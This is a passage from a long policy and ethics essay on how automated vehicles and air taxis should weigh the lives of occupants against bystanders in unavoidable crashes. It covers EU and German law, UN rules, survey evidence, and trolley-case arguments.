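For now, the clauses apply to few cars because the EU lets manufacturers register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year. In March 2026 the European Commission opened the way to unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves, but it did not change the second annex, so all four clauses remain in force.

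### Whether the clauses cover a breakdown

The annex puts its clauses on unavoidable risk in the part about critical traffic situations, such as an obstacle that suddenly appears. The separate parts on failures and on the minimal risk manoeuvre do not repeat the ban on subordinating lives outside the vehicle to lives inside it. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the ban applies when a working car meets a fallen tree, but not when a car's brakes are failing.

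The regulation's definitions suggest the opposite. The heading above the ban includes "emergency operation", which the regulation defines as a response to events that require prompt action to limit harm to health or property. Its definition of failure scenarios states that a failure may lead to emergency operation. Brakes failing on a busy road would seem to qualify. Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, from a Slovak law faculty, also treats minimal risk manoeuvres as part of a vehicle's emergency measures.

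The second reading is better. Under the first, a car would have to protect a pedestrian equally if a tree fell in front of it, but could sacrifice her if its own brakes failed. It would be strange to relax the duty in the case where the manufacturer is most responsible. Still, a manufacturer has to work this out from definitions several pages apart. The Commission could settle the question by adding one cross-reference to the rule that a failing car must stop in the safest possible place.

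### Vulnerability without personal characteristics

Two of the clauses are in tension. The car should consider how vulnerable people are, but it must not weight them by personal characteristics. Age is a personal characteristic that also affects vulnerability. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 20-year-old to die if a car hits them at 30 km/h.

Age can affect whom a vehicle hits even when its planner values all lives equally. If the planner estimates that a younger person has a 10% chance of dying if hit and an older person has a 30% chance, it will steer towards the younger person to minimise expected deaths.

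One way to reconcile the clauses is to treat vulnerability as depending on how someone is travelling. A cyclist has no bodywork around her whatever her age, and sensors can recognise a bicycle far more reliably than they can estimate an age. Under this reading, the planner may use different injury estimates for pedestrians, cyclists and people in cars, but not for old and young pedestrians, so it loses some accuracy. The regulation also uses "should" for vulnerability and "shall not" for personal characteristics, so the prohibition ought to prevail where they conflict.

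### The German source

The phrase "unavoidable alternative risk to human life" in point 2.1.1.1 of the EU regulation is odd English, and it almost certainly comes from section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act. Germany's parliament added that section in 2021, a year before the EU regulation. It requires an accident-avoidance system that takes account of the importance of different legal interests and gives human life the highest priority. When an alternative danger to human lives is unavoidable, the system may not give further weight to personal characteristics. The EU regulation's recitals don't credit German law, but the wording matches closely.

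Section 1e has no clause about people inside and outside the vehicle. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a government-appointed group under the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, had addressed the subject in the twenty rules it published in June 2017.

Under Rule 7, "the protection of human life enjoys top priority" in dangerous situations that remain unavoidable despite all technical precautions. As far as technically possible, designers must program systems to "accept damage to animals or property in a conflict" if this prevents personal injury. The rule therefore covers the injury to the cyclist's wrist, which the EU's point 1.1.2(d) does not. It ranks people above animals and property but does not specify whether a car should hit a dog or a parked motorcycle.

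Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also makes three statements that are harder to reconcile: nobody may offset victims against one another, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and the parties involved in creating mobility risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

### Whether numbers may count

The first two of those statements seem to conflict, because software that reduces the number of people injured will sometimes hit one person instead of several. The Commission's explanation depends on when the choice is made. Before any accident, nobody knows who the victims will be, and a rule that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest. Once there is an identifiable person on the pavement, nobody may sacrifice her to save others.

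The taxi example shows that the equal-benefit condition is hard to meet. In the original version, with a 0.5% risk at the crossing, rolling on lowers the total harm from 0.006 to 0.005. Someone equally likely to be a passenger, the driver behind or the pedestrian would want the taxi to roll on. But the rule doesn't meet the condition, because it raises the risk from zero to 0.005 for a person who only walks.

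The Commission's members rejected sacrificing one person to save several, but thought it might be different if several people were already in immediate danger and the only question was how many to save. They reported that they had not agreed on this and recommended further study.

Neither section 1e nor the EU regulation settles whether a car may endanger a bystander to save a larger number of occupants. The ban on weighting people by personal characteristics doesn't prevent a car from counting lives, because a headcount is not a personal characteristic. If a minibus can save its eight passengers only by endangering one pedestrian, giving each life equal weight favours the passengers. The pedestrian is endangered because she is outnumbered, and the same would happen if she were in another car. On a plain reading, this complies with point 2.1.1.2, but it is much harder to reconcile with rule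 9.

### Who creates the risk

The EU's clause on lives outside the vehicle seems to derive from the last statement in the German Commission's rule 9. But it separates people by whether they are in the automated vehicle, rather than by whether they take part in creating the risk, as the German rule does.

In the taxi example, the driver behind is outside the taxi, so the EU clause protects him and the pedestrian equally. Under rule 9, he may count as involved, since he brought a car onto the road too. The pedestrian would then be the only uninvolved person, and the taxi would have to stop in its lane even though doing so would cause more total harm.

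Much then depends on whether passengers count as "involved". They ordered the trip, and the taxi wouldn't be on that road without customers. However, they didn't design the brakes or decide when to service them, and a six-year-old passenger had no say in any of it. If only manufacturers and operators create the risk, the rule prevents a company from sacrificing strangers to save its equipment but gives little guidance on choosing between passengers and pedestrians.

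The EU's line is cruder but easier to apply. Software can usually detect whether someone is inside the car, but it can't determine whether they share responsibility for the danger, a question that takes courts months to answer. However, the EU clause gives a pedestrian no advantage over the driver of a speeding car.

### The UN rules

The UN rules of June 2026 treat unavoidable collisions differently from the EU's rules. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". If a collision can't be avoided, the system must "aim to mitigate its severity". Sidley describes the performance requirements as general and qualitative, and its account of them includes nothing like the EU's ban on ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its occupants.

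A duty to reduce the severity of a crash works only if severity is measured well. Crash engineers often use the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact, and GlobalAutoRegs lists thresholds of this kind among the changes proposed for the UN reporting rules. This measure would be a terrible guide to whom a car should hit. A 1,500 kg car that hits a wall at 50 km/h loses all 50 km/h. If the same car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle, it loses only about 3 km/h, so the collision with the cyclist counts as far less severe by this measure.

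Nobody has proposed using the measure for that purpose, but a manufacturer has to choose some measure. Without a clause on whose injuries count, that choice could unintentionally favour the car's occupants.

The UN rules don't override the European clauses, because the 1998 agreement, as Sidley notes, lets governments keep stricter requirements. The longer term is less certain, because the European Commission gave alignment with the UN framework as one reason for its 2026 amendment. If the EU replaced its own approval requirements with the UN's, the ban would disappear unless someone carried it over.

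### Britain, China and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with these vehicles than without them.

Both results could in theory come with more deaths outside the vehicles. Suppose human drivers on certain roads kill 50 people in cars and 50 outside them each year. If automated cars reduced deaths inside to 20 but raised deaths outside to 60, the total would fall from 100 to 80, even though 20% more pedestrians, cyclists and others outside would die.

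The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission knew about this problem. Their joint report, which led to the Act, discussed "equity in the distribution of risk" alongside possible safety standards. The Act's two aims don't include it, but the statement of principles could, and in 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the statement should contain. A sentence requiring that no group of road users become less safe would deal with the example above. It would be weaker than the EU clause in a single emergency but easier to check, since police already record how each victim was travelling.

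China's 2025 ethics guidance for developers of automated driving puts people and safety first, but it is advisory. The country's binding standard, GB 44721:2026, contains the stopping duties described earlier. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, these duties rank places to stop rather than people.

The United States had no federal regulation specific to automated driving systems as of March 2026, according to Sidley. NHTSA's voluntary guidance of September 2016 had a section on ethical considerations, in which the agency recognised that protecting one car's occupants could endanger another's. The agency asked companies to settle such conflicts openly, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. It dropped the section from the next version, a year later.

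Ethics seems unlikely to return to NHTSA's guidance soon. GlobalAutoRegs lists fifteen possible chapters for the new guidance NHTSA is preparing, and none is about ethics or the distribution of risk. When NHTSA requested comments on the draft UN rules in January 2026, it asked about technical merit, conflicts with American standards, effects on innovation, and data.

Federal vehicle standards must also be specific and objective, as Sidley explains, so a duty not to subordinate someone's life is harder to write into a standard than a braking distance. NHTSA could meet this requirement by setting tests, for example by presenting a car with simulated failures and checking whether the number of passengers aboard changes how it treats a pedestrian. Until it does, American courts will mostly decide after a crash whether a company's choice was reasonable, and different juries may reach different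 answers about the same software.

For now, states could write their own clauses on whose life counts. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. If it passed without such a clause, it might prevent states from adopting one.

### Animals as road users

In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with how technology affects animals, asked the UN's working party on automated vehicles to include animals in its definition of "other road user". The draft rules already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. But some experts pointed out that the definition was critical to the rules and asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects.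 The group postponed the question to a July meeting in Brussels, so the rules went to a vote in June without the change.

Three proposals at the July meeting would change the guidance document instead. One, published by UNECE, would interpret "other road user" to include children and animals, on the grounds that neither can be expected to respond predictably to traffic rules or a vehicle's signals. Another, also recorded by UNECE, would add both to the examples of safety-relevant objects, including when they are under the vehicle. The third would mention animals in the driving situations used for tests. The working party sent the guidance document to the World Forum in November, but GlobalAutoRegs' summary of it records no decision about animals.

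The objection about insects is easy to answer because laws can specify which animals they cover. British law requires a driver to stop after hitting a horse, cow, donkey, mule, sheep, pig, goat or dog, but not an insect or a cat. The European Commission's rules for self-parking cars define a "smallest relevant object" that the car must be able to detect, and the UN could set a similar minimum size for animals.

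Deciding how the car should respond to an animal is harder than detecting it. Counting a deer as a road user wouldn't make it equal to a person. If it did, a car might swerve towards oncoming traffic to save two deer at the risk of one driver, which rule 7 of the German code forbids. A sensible rule would require the car to notice the animal and slow down for it when that is safe, but would put people first if there is a conflict.

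The change would also help people, because software that checks for a cat under a stationary car is more likely to find a toddler, and it might have found the woman under the Cruise taxi. The European rules also cover animals inside the car. A self-parking car that isn't designed to carry occupants while it parks may operate only when no person or animal is inside.

### Aircraft with people aboard

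European rules for small passenger aircraft that take off vertically, most of them electric, largely avoid ranking occupants against people on the ground. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out two categories in its 2019 special condition for these aircraft. After a critical loss of thrust, a "Basic" aircraft must be able to make a controlled emergency landing, while an "Enhanced" aircraft must be able to fly on and land at a suitable site. Any aircraft that carries paying passengers or flies over congested areas must be Enhanced.

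EASA's guidance also sets limits on how often catastrophic failures may occur.

| Category | Passengers | Maximum rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0–1 | 1 in 10 million |
| Basic | 2–6 | 1 in 100 million |
| Basic | 7–9 | 1 in a billion |
| Enhanced | Any number up to 9 | 1 in a billion |

In the Basic category, the limit gets stricter as the number of people aboard rises, but in the Enhanced category a two-seater must be as reliable as a nine-seater. This makes sense if the limit is also meant to protect people on the ground, because a falling aircraft endangers them however many seats it has. The limit is about a thousand times stricter than the one in NATO's standard for military drones.

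This approach resembles the minimum requirement for cars discussed earlier, under which a vehicle would need enough backup systems to leave a lane of moving traffic after any single fault. Because the manufacturer pays for extra motors and batteries, the pilot or software rarely has to choose between passengers and pedestrians.

Older aviation rules protect people on the ground by regulating how high aircraft fly. In Europe, an aircraft crossing a town or an open-air crowd must normally fly high enough to land in an emergency "without undue hazard to persons or property on the surface". US rules use the same phrase but require such a height everywhere, in case an engine fails. Neither rule mentions the people aboard.

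Pilots flying by sight in Europe must also stay at least 300 metres above the highest obstacle near their route over a town. From 300 metres, a light aircraft with a glide ratio of 9 can glide 2.7 km in still air. That is enough to clear a small town, but not to get out of Paris from its centre, so the general rule may require the pilot to fly much higher or fly around the city.

These duties apply before anything breaks. They don't require a pilot whose engine has failed to crash into a wood to spare a playing field. The pilot should already have chosen a height and route that left somewhere better to land. Drone and robotaxi operators also choose routes, so a regulator could hold them to the same standard without asking how their software ranks lives in the last few seconds before a crash.

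### Rockets with a crew

Launch safety rules go furthest in putting the public ahead of people aboard. If the Space Shuttle had headed for a populated area, American range safety officers could have destroyed it with its crew inside, using explosive charges on its boosters. After Challenger broke apart in 1986, an officer used these charges to destroy the two boosters, which were still flying.

US licensing rules for commercial space launches limit expected public casualties to 1 in 10,000 per launch. The limit doesn't count crew or passengers, whose safety Congress has largely barred the FAA from regulating until 2028. Instead, companies must tell paying passengers in writing what the risks are and that the government hasn't certified the vehicle as safe for them.

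NASA's requirements for its own crewed rockets keep this order and still give the crew a chance to survive. If a rocket has a destruct system, the command to destroy it must first trigger the crew's escape, then allow enough time for them to get away before the rocket is destroyed. This delay reduces the public's safety margin. A rocket travelling at 1 km per second covers 3 km in a three-second delay, so the officer has to send the command while the rocket is at least 3 km farther from people than would be necessary without the delay.

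In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that killing innocent passengers for that purpose violated their right to life and their human dignity, even if they probably had only minutes to live. It did not object on those grounds to shooting down an aircraft that was empty or carried only the attackers.

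Astronauts, unlike airline passengers, know about the destruct system and agree to fly with it. A robotaxi passenger is in between, because she chose the ride but nobody has told her how the software would weigh her life against a pedestrian's. The EU regulation allows more than one approach.

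## Should occupants or bystanders come first?

Outside the EU, most manufacturers can choose to put occupants first, put bystanders first, or weigh everyone equally. The choice involves moral arguments about who should bear the danger of a trip, and a factual claim that people won't ride in a car that might sacrifice them.

### Occupants first

The case for putting occupants first has three premises:

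1. A company owes special care to the people who buy its cars or ride in them.
2. A vehicle controls the fate of the people inside it more surely than the fate of anyone outside.
3. People will not ride in a car that may sacrifice them, so they will stay in more dangerous human-driven cars and more people will die overall.

Companies owe their passengers special care. A bus operator, for example, has to maintain the seats and doors for its passengers but has no such duty to strangers. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, accepts that a manufacturer may have a special obligation to protect its passengers. But this kind of duty normally concerns how much of its own money and effort a company should spend on someone. It doesn't permit the company to move a danger onto a third person, just as a bodyguard's duty to a client doesn't permit pulling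 a passer-by into the line of fire.

A defender of putting occupants first could reply that carmakers already shift risk onto people outside the car. A heavy SUV protects its occupants at the expense of people in smaller cars, and the law allows it. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a Google patent under which a car could move away from a lorry for its own safety, even if this brought it closer to a small car on the other side. These examples show that people tolerate some shifting of risk, but not that it is fair. Special care for occupants is a good reason to fit better backup brakes, but not to give a pedestrian's life less weight.

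Mercedes-Benz made the argument from control famous. At the 2016 Paris Motor Show, Christoph von Hugo, the company's manager of driver assistance and active safety, was asked about a car that could save only some of the people in danger. "Save the one in the car," he answered, according to Carsales' *Save the driver, says Benz*. *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016) reported his reasoning that a car that sacrificed its occupants couldn't predict what would happen next to the people it had spared.

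The outcome of a swerve is uncertain, but expected harm already includes that uncertainty, so giving the passenger priority because of it would count it twice. Suppose a taxi can go straight on, with a 60% chance of killing a pedestrian, or swerve into a wall, with a 20% chance of killing its passenger. If the swerve only halves the danger to the pedestrian, because the taxi may bounce back into her, the expected harm of swerving is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 deaths, against 0.6 for going straight on, so the taxi should swerve. If the swerve reduces the danger to her by only a quarter, its expected harm rises to 0.65 deaths and the taxi should go straight on.

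Uncertainty about harm to people outside the vehicle is not by itself a reason to give them less weight. The software may have much less information about them than about occupants, but its estimates for them could be too low as easily as too high. The vehicle's control over the outcome can also favour the pedestrian. For example, hard braking may be almost certain to save her, with only a small risk to a passenger who has a seat belt and an airbag.

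Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, soon disowned the remarks. It said that the press had misquoted von Hugo and that the company had never decided to favour occupants. It added that choosing one person over another was illegal in Germany, and that neither programmers nor automated systems were "entitled to weigh the value of human lives" (Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*). Jalopnik thought that either choice would hurt Mercedes, because favouring occupants sounds monstrous from a luxury brand and favouring pedestrians puts off buyers.

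Daimler's statement leaves open how its cars should behave. Even if a company refuses to put a value on lives, it still has to decide how hard its cars brake when a pedestrian is ahead and a lorry is close behind.

*All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) still cites von Hugo's original remarks as an announced plan, despite the correction. One expert interviewed for the paper said that several companies put occupants' survival first. That is hearsay, but it suggests that von Hugo's view was not unusual in the industry.

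### Would people refuse to ride?

If the third premise is true, there is a strong case for putting occupants first, even for someone who cares equally about everyone. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people a year on certain roads if they did all the driving. Automated cars doing all the driving would kill 20 if they gave everyone equal weight, or 21 if they put occupants first. With equal weight and half of all trips automated, 60 people die. Putting occupants first would lower that total if it raised the automated share above about 50.6%, so even a tiny increase in the number of people who ride would justify it.

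Most of the evidence for such an effect comes from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), which *Science* published in 2016. They ran six online surveys of Americans and paid each participant 25 cents.

| Survey | People | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Killing one passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger |
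| 2 | 451 | The same choice, with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car that they would share with a relative | Median likelihood of 50 out of 100 if it always protected passengers, 19 if it minimised deaths |
| 4 | 267 | A car that kills its passenger to save ten people | Median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but 33 for their own |
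| 5 | 376 | A law that requires the sacrifice | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car with or without such a law | Median likelihood of 21 with the law, 59 without |

These results show a social dilemma in which people approve of cars that minimise deaths and want others to have them, but would rather own one that protects its occupants. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths might cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying a safer technology.

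The surveys are weaker evidence about what people would actually buy. Few participants could have had experience with driverless cars in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that opinion might change. The third survey asked people to picture a car killing them and a relative, then asked whether they would buy it. A real buyer would compare prices and crash records, and would face a tiny chance of such a sacrifice. The median likelihood of buying even the self-protective car was only 50.

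People's preferences also depend on whether they imagine riding with others. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), a review that covers the same research, reports that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimised deaths. It adds that cars carry fewer than 1.5 people on average, so most trips are made alone.

Krügel and Uhl tested whether people are equally selfish about small risks. In December 2021 they asked 1,807 people in Germany to choose how far left or right to position a driverless car between two other vehicles. A crash was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. The middle position was safest for the driverless car, and moving towards either vehicle made a crash with that vehicle more likely.

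On average, participants moved the driverless car away from the vehicle with more people in it, even though this raised the overall chance of a crash. They did much the same whether the car was empty or they imagined themselves inside. For each extra person in the fuller vehicle, they moved the car about 2.2 steps on the 99-step scale when it was empty and 1.6 when they imagined being in it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92% knew that the middle was safest, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the main result.

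This is encouraging, but the sacrifice was small. The risk rose slowly near the middle and steeply towards the edges, so a shift of a few steps added little to the imaginary passenger's risk. Krügel and Uhl also acknowledge that participants may not have identified with the passenger, and suggest repeating the experiment with real money that participants lose if their car crashes.

In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, the most direct recent test, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 1,032 Koreans to choose between hypothetical cars. The cars differed in price, annual accident risk, who was liable, whether the algorithm was personalised, and whether they protected the driver or a pedestrian. Whom the car protected did not significantly affect its appeal, but a lower accident risk did, as did making manufacturers or software developers liable instead of drivers.

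The average may hide opposing preferences, since men, city residents and people with lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protected the driver. The choices were also hypothetical. But participants saw the ranking alongside price and safety, as they would in a showroom, so this experiment is a better guide to adoption than a survey about the ranking alone.

Other results don't fit a simple preference for self-protection. Milford and colleagues describe a 2023 survey by Sui in which 460 people were reluctant to sacrifice themselves for five others. They preferred and were more willing to buy a "hybrid" car that limited self-sacrifice but minimised deaths when only pedestrians were in danger.

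The adoption premise is therefore unproven, and the newer evidence is mostly against it. Robotaxis weaken it further, because passengers are choosing a ride and usually don't know how the software ranks their safety. The psychologist Kurt Gray told Science News that cars that always protected passengers would still reduce accidents, because they wouldn't speed, text or drive drunk. That is probably true, but cars with any other ranking would also avoid speeding, texting and drunk driving.

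People outside the vehicle can also hold back adoption. A resident who never takes a robotaxi can vote for a council that bans them, and she would have good reason to if a company openly ranked her life below its customers' lives.

### Bystanders first

The case for putting bystanders first is that, unlike occupants, they did not choose the trip, do not gain from it and have no vehicle around them for protection.

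Milford and colleagues interviewed 46 experts, most of whom had worked on developing automated vehicles, and many thought it mattered who had chosen to take the risk. The experts considered a car that must either hit a fallen boulder, killing its occupant, or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. Eight said the occupant should bear the danger, even when the interviewers changed details about the people involved. One explained that the occupant "has decided to take the risk of traveling" and the pedestrian hadn't.

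But a passenger who chooses a ride hasn't agreed to die in it, and one who can't drive because of a disability may have little choice. The best reply is that her consent doesn't have to go that far. If someone must bear a danger that the trip created, the passenger has a weaker complaint than a person who had nothing to do with the trip. This is convincing when the risks are similar, but much less so when protecting a stranger from a slight danger would almost certainly kill the passenger.

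The argument that occupants should bear more risk because they benefit from the ride is weaker, since people outside the car may benefit too. If robotaxis replace worse human drivers, a pedestrian is safer even if she never rides in one. She could answer that this general improvement doesn't entitle a company to use her as a buffer when one of its cars fails. A doctor who has saved many patients still can't endanger one to protect his own equipment. That is a good answer to a company that wants to save its car, but the analogy doesn't extend to protecting a passenger.

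Pedestrians' lack of a protective shell is a reason to protect them, and a careful planner already accounts for it when estimating each person's risk. If a collision has a 40% chance of killing a pedestrian and a 2% chance of killing a passenger, the pedestrian's risk counts twenty times as much when both lives are weighted equally. Giving pedestrians extra priority for being vulnerable would count their vulnerability twice.

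There is still a fairness argument for putting bystanders first, because pedestrians and cyclists already face more danger than people in cars. *What should AI see?* (2022) describes a European expert group's recommendation that cars may treat vulnerable groups differently to correct such inequalities, and *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* warns that a selfish distribution of risk would make these inequalities worse. But manufacturers can correct most of the imbalance by having cars drive more slowly and leave wider gaps on ordinary trips, which helps far more people than a special rule for rare breakdowns.

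Surveys disagree about whether a car should sacrifice one passenger to save one pedestrian. Only 23% of Bonnefon and colleagues' participants approved. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, most people preferred to sacrifice the passenger, but moved towards sacrificing the pedestrian as the number of passengers grew. Participants who took a pedestrian's perspective still protected pedestrians more than the others did. The surveys' results may differ partly because Bonnefon's car had to swerve to kill its passenger, and people often dislike causing a death by acting.

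The largest survey, the Moral Machine, was a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should kill. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) reports that it collected 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people. Visitors' three dominant preferences, published in 2018, were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also leaned towards saving pedestrians over passengers, but this was not a dominant preference.

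*Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* reports a later laboratory experiment in which 34 participants judged similar dilemmas. They preferred sacrificing passengers to sacrificing pedestrians, but their preference for saving the larger group was more than three times as strong on a standard measure of effect size.

### Equal weight

Under the third position, every life counts equally, and people choosing a rule before they knew their place in an accident would choose one that minimises the total risk.

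Most people accept that lives have equal worth, but this doesn't imply that a car should always save the greater number. One of Milford and colleagues' experts compared the car's choice to one in a hospital, where doctors may not kill a healthy person for organs that would save ten others. Equal worth might instead require equal chances. *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?* (Matros, Bilen and Matros, 2026) reports strong support across three experiments for giving passengers and pedestrians a 50:50 chance of survival, even when one option would save more people.

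A coin toss treats everyone alike, but with one passenger against five pedestrians, three people would die on average, compared with one if the car always saved the larger group. Someone who was equally likely to be any of the six would have a 50% chance of surviving the coin toss and an 83% chance if the car saved the five. Patrick Lin, in *Autonomes Fahren* (2015), also finds it troubling to leave lives to chance when there may be reasons to prefer one outcome. A coin toss makes more sense for breaking exact ties.

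The hospital comparison raises a different problem, which is that counting only expected deaths ignores whether the person harmed was already in danger. The patient was in no danger until the doctor chose her, and a pedestrian on the pavement is in a similar position if a car swerves towards her to save its passengers.

The argument from a rule chosen in advance has the same gap as the German ethics commission's version, because real people know roughly whether they will be riding or outside the car. Out of self-interest, someone who only walks would choose a rule that puts bystanders first, while someone who takes a robotaxi twice a day would choose one that favors occupants.

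A defender can reply that this is why people should choose without that knowledge. A rule is hardly fair if people would support it only while they own cars. Choosing this way tests whether a rule is fair, but it no longer shows that the rule benefits everyone.

Giving every life equal weight doesn't settle how to compare risks either. Krügel and Uhl compare a 1 in 2 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 3 chance that two people die. The expected deaths are 0.5 and 0.67, so a planner that minimises expected deaths would choose the first option. But that option exposes one person to a higher risk than anyone faces in the second, and someone who values all lives equally could reasonably object to concentrating the danger.

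### Five hard cases

The three orderings give different answers when cases become less tidy.

| Case | Occupants first | Bystanders first | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child aboard against an adult pedestrian, at equal risk | Protect the child | Protect the pedestrian | A tie |
| An empty taxi against a pedestrian | Protect the pedestrian | Protect the pedestrian | Protect the pedestrian |
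| An air taxi that can land beside a crowd or in a river | Choose whichever is safer for passengers | Choose the river | Depends on the numbers |
| One passenger against a cyclist who caused the danger | Protect the passenger | Protect the cyclist | A tie |
| One passenger against five pedestrians | Protect the passenger | Protect the five | Protect the five |

The argument that passengers chose to ride does not apply to a six-year-old whose parents put her in the taxi. One of Milford and colleagues' experts replied that parents who choose the vehicle must accept the danger for their children. But parents can accept responsibility for a child without giving up her claim to protection. Ranking children above adults would avoid this problem but create others. Software may misjudge ages, and European law forbids weighting people by personal characteristics. The child's case suggests that bystanders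 have a stronger claim against the company than against its passengers.

All three positions agree about an empty taxi, provided its sensors correctly detect that it is empty. If a seat sensor mistakes a shopping bag for a passenger, an occupants-first taxi could endanger a pedestrian when no one is inside, and an equal-weight taxi could do the same in a close case. An advantage of strictly putting bystanders first is that a faulty seat sensor could never make the taxi choose a more dangerous option for a pedestrian, because the taxi would consider its passengers only to break ties.

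**An air taxi over a crowd.** Suppose an air taxi with four passengers loses power beside an open-air concert. If it lands in a river, each passenger has a 30% chance of dying, for a total of 1.2 expected deaths. If it lands on the concert field, each passenger has a 5% chance of dying, but the landing would also kill two people in the crowd on average, for a total of 2.2 expected deaths. An aircraft that gives everyone equal weight would land in the river, as would one that puts bystanders first. An aircraft that puts occupants first would land on the field.

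Now suppose the concert is over and one person is walking across the field, with a 10% chance of dying if the air taxi lands there. Landing in the field would now cause 0.3 expected deaths, while landing in the river would still cause 1.2. Weighting everyone equally now favors the field, but a strict bystanders-first rule still favors the river, even though this adds one expected passenger death to remove a 10% risk to the walker. The argument from protection also favors the passengers here, since people in a falling aircraft may be in more danger than people under a solid roof.

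A cyclist rides through a red light in front of a taxi with weakening brakes, and the taxi can avoid her only by hitting a wall. Ten of Milford and colleagues' experts thought that responsibility mattered, and some would assign more risk to a person who broke the rules. But death is far too harsh a penalty for running a red light, and a car can't detect whether her own brakes failed. The taxi company also shares the blame, because a taxi with sound brakes might have stopped in time.

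Krügel and Uhl's participants gave a cyclist marginally more room than a car with one person in it, although a crash would have killed either person. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. Krügel and Uhl suggest that one possible justification for the extra room is that cyclists endanger others less. That argument would support protecting cyclists in general, including careless ones.

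A car may rely on other people following the rules when it chooses a speed. It can cross a green light at 40 km/h without slowing down in case a cyclist runs the red. But if a cyclist does ride out in front of it, the car shouldn't give her life less weight because she made a mistake.

Putting occupants first is least attractive when it means saving one passenger instead of five pedestrians. Bonnefon and colleagues found strong approval for sacrificing the passenger once five or more lives were at stake. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, 2021) found in four experiments that most participants programmed their own cars to save five pedestrians instead of the driver, though the perceived risk of injury affected their choices. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*,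 2017) got a similar result with a virtual-reality driving task in which participants could choose to sacrifice themselves.

The reverse case, such as the minibus with eight passengers, is harder. Weighing everyone equally would mean sacrificing the one pedestrian, while putting bystanders first would mean sacrificing everyone aboard. Many people would hesitate to accept either result, particularly if the pedestrian was on the pavement and in no danger until the minibus turned towards her.

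Giving occupants and bystanders equal weight produces the most reasonable answers overall, but a failing vehicle needs two further rules. It should favour people outside in ties and near-ties, because the danger comes from a machine that a company put on the road. It should also have a strong presumption against steering at someone who was previously safe. A strict bystanders-first rule would meet both requirements, but it could sacrifice many passengers, as the example of the walker in the field shows.

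### Do trolley cases help?

Several of these cases assume that a vehicle can predict with certainty who will die. Nyholm and Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, object that reasoning about risks is "categorically different" from reasoning about certain outcomes. Trolley cases also usually leave out who was responsible for the danger.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that such dilemmas can arise. As Keeling summarises his argument, a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the dilemma, while one moving too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) argues from the physics of tyres that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, so the car has no dilemma to solve.

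Both arguments apply better to working vehicles than to failing ones. Davnall's answer depends on good brakes, and Lin points out that braking hard may be wrong even in a working car if the road is wet or another car is close behind. A failing vehicle can have too little control to avoid harm but enough to affect who is harmed. A car that has lost its brakes on a long hill may still have its steering and ten seconds to use it. The drone that glides from 120 metres has about a minute.

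Keeling argues that trolley cases are useful however rarely they occur. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that doesn't exist but still helps to predict how real gases behave. Because a trolley case removes uncertainty, it can show which features of an action matter morally.

He also explains where the results fit into a decision under risk. The calculation works like an expected-harm sum, except that each outcome has a moral value instead of a severity. Sensors and crash data provide the probabilities. Trolley cases help with the values, for example by testing whether killing someone is worse than letting someone die, a question that sensor data cannot answer.

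One of Keeling's examples shows that avoiding harm isn't the only thing that matters. A motorcyclist is sliding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car could brake and let him hit the crowd, or drive into him, killing him but saving the crowd. A rule that only minimised deaths would require the car to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, because killing someone is different from letting people die.

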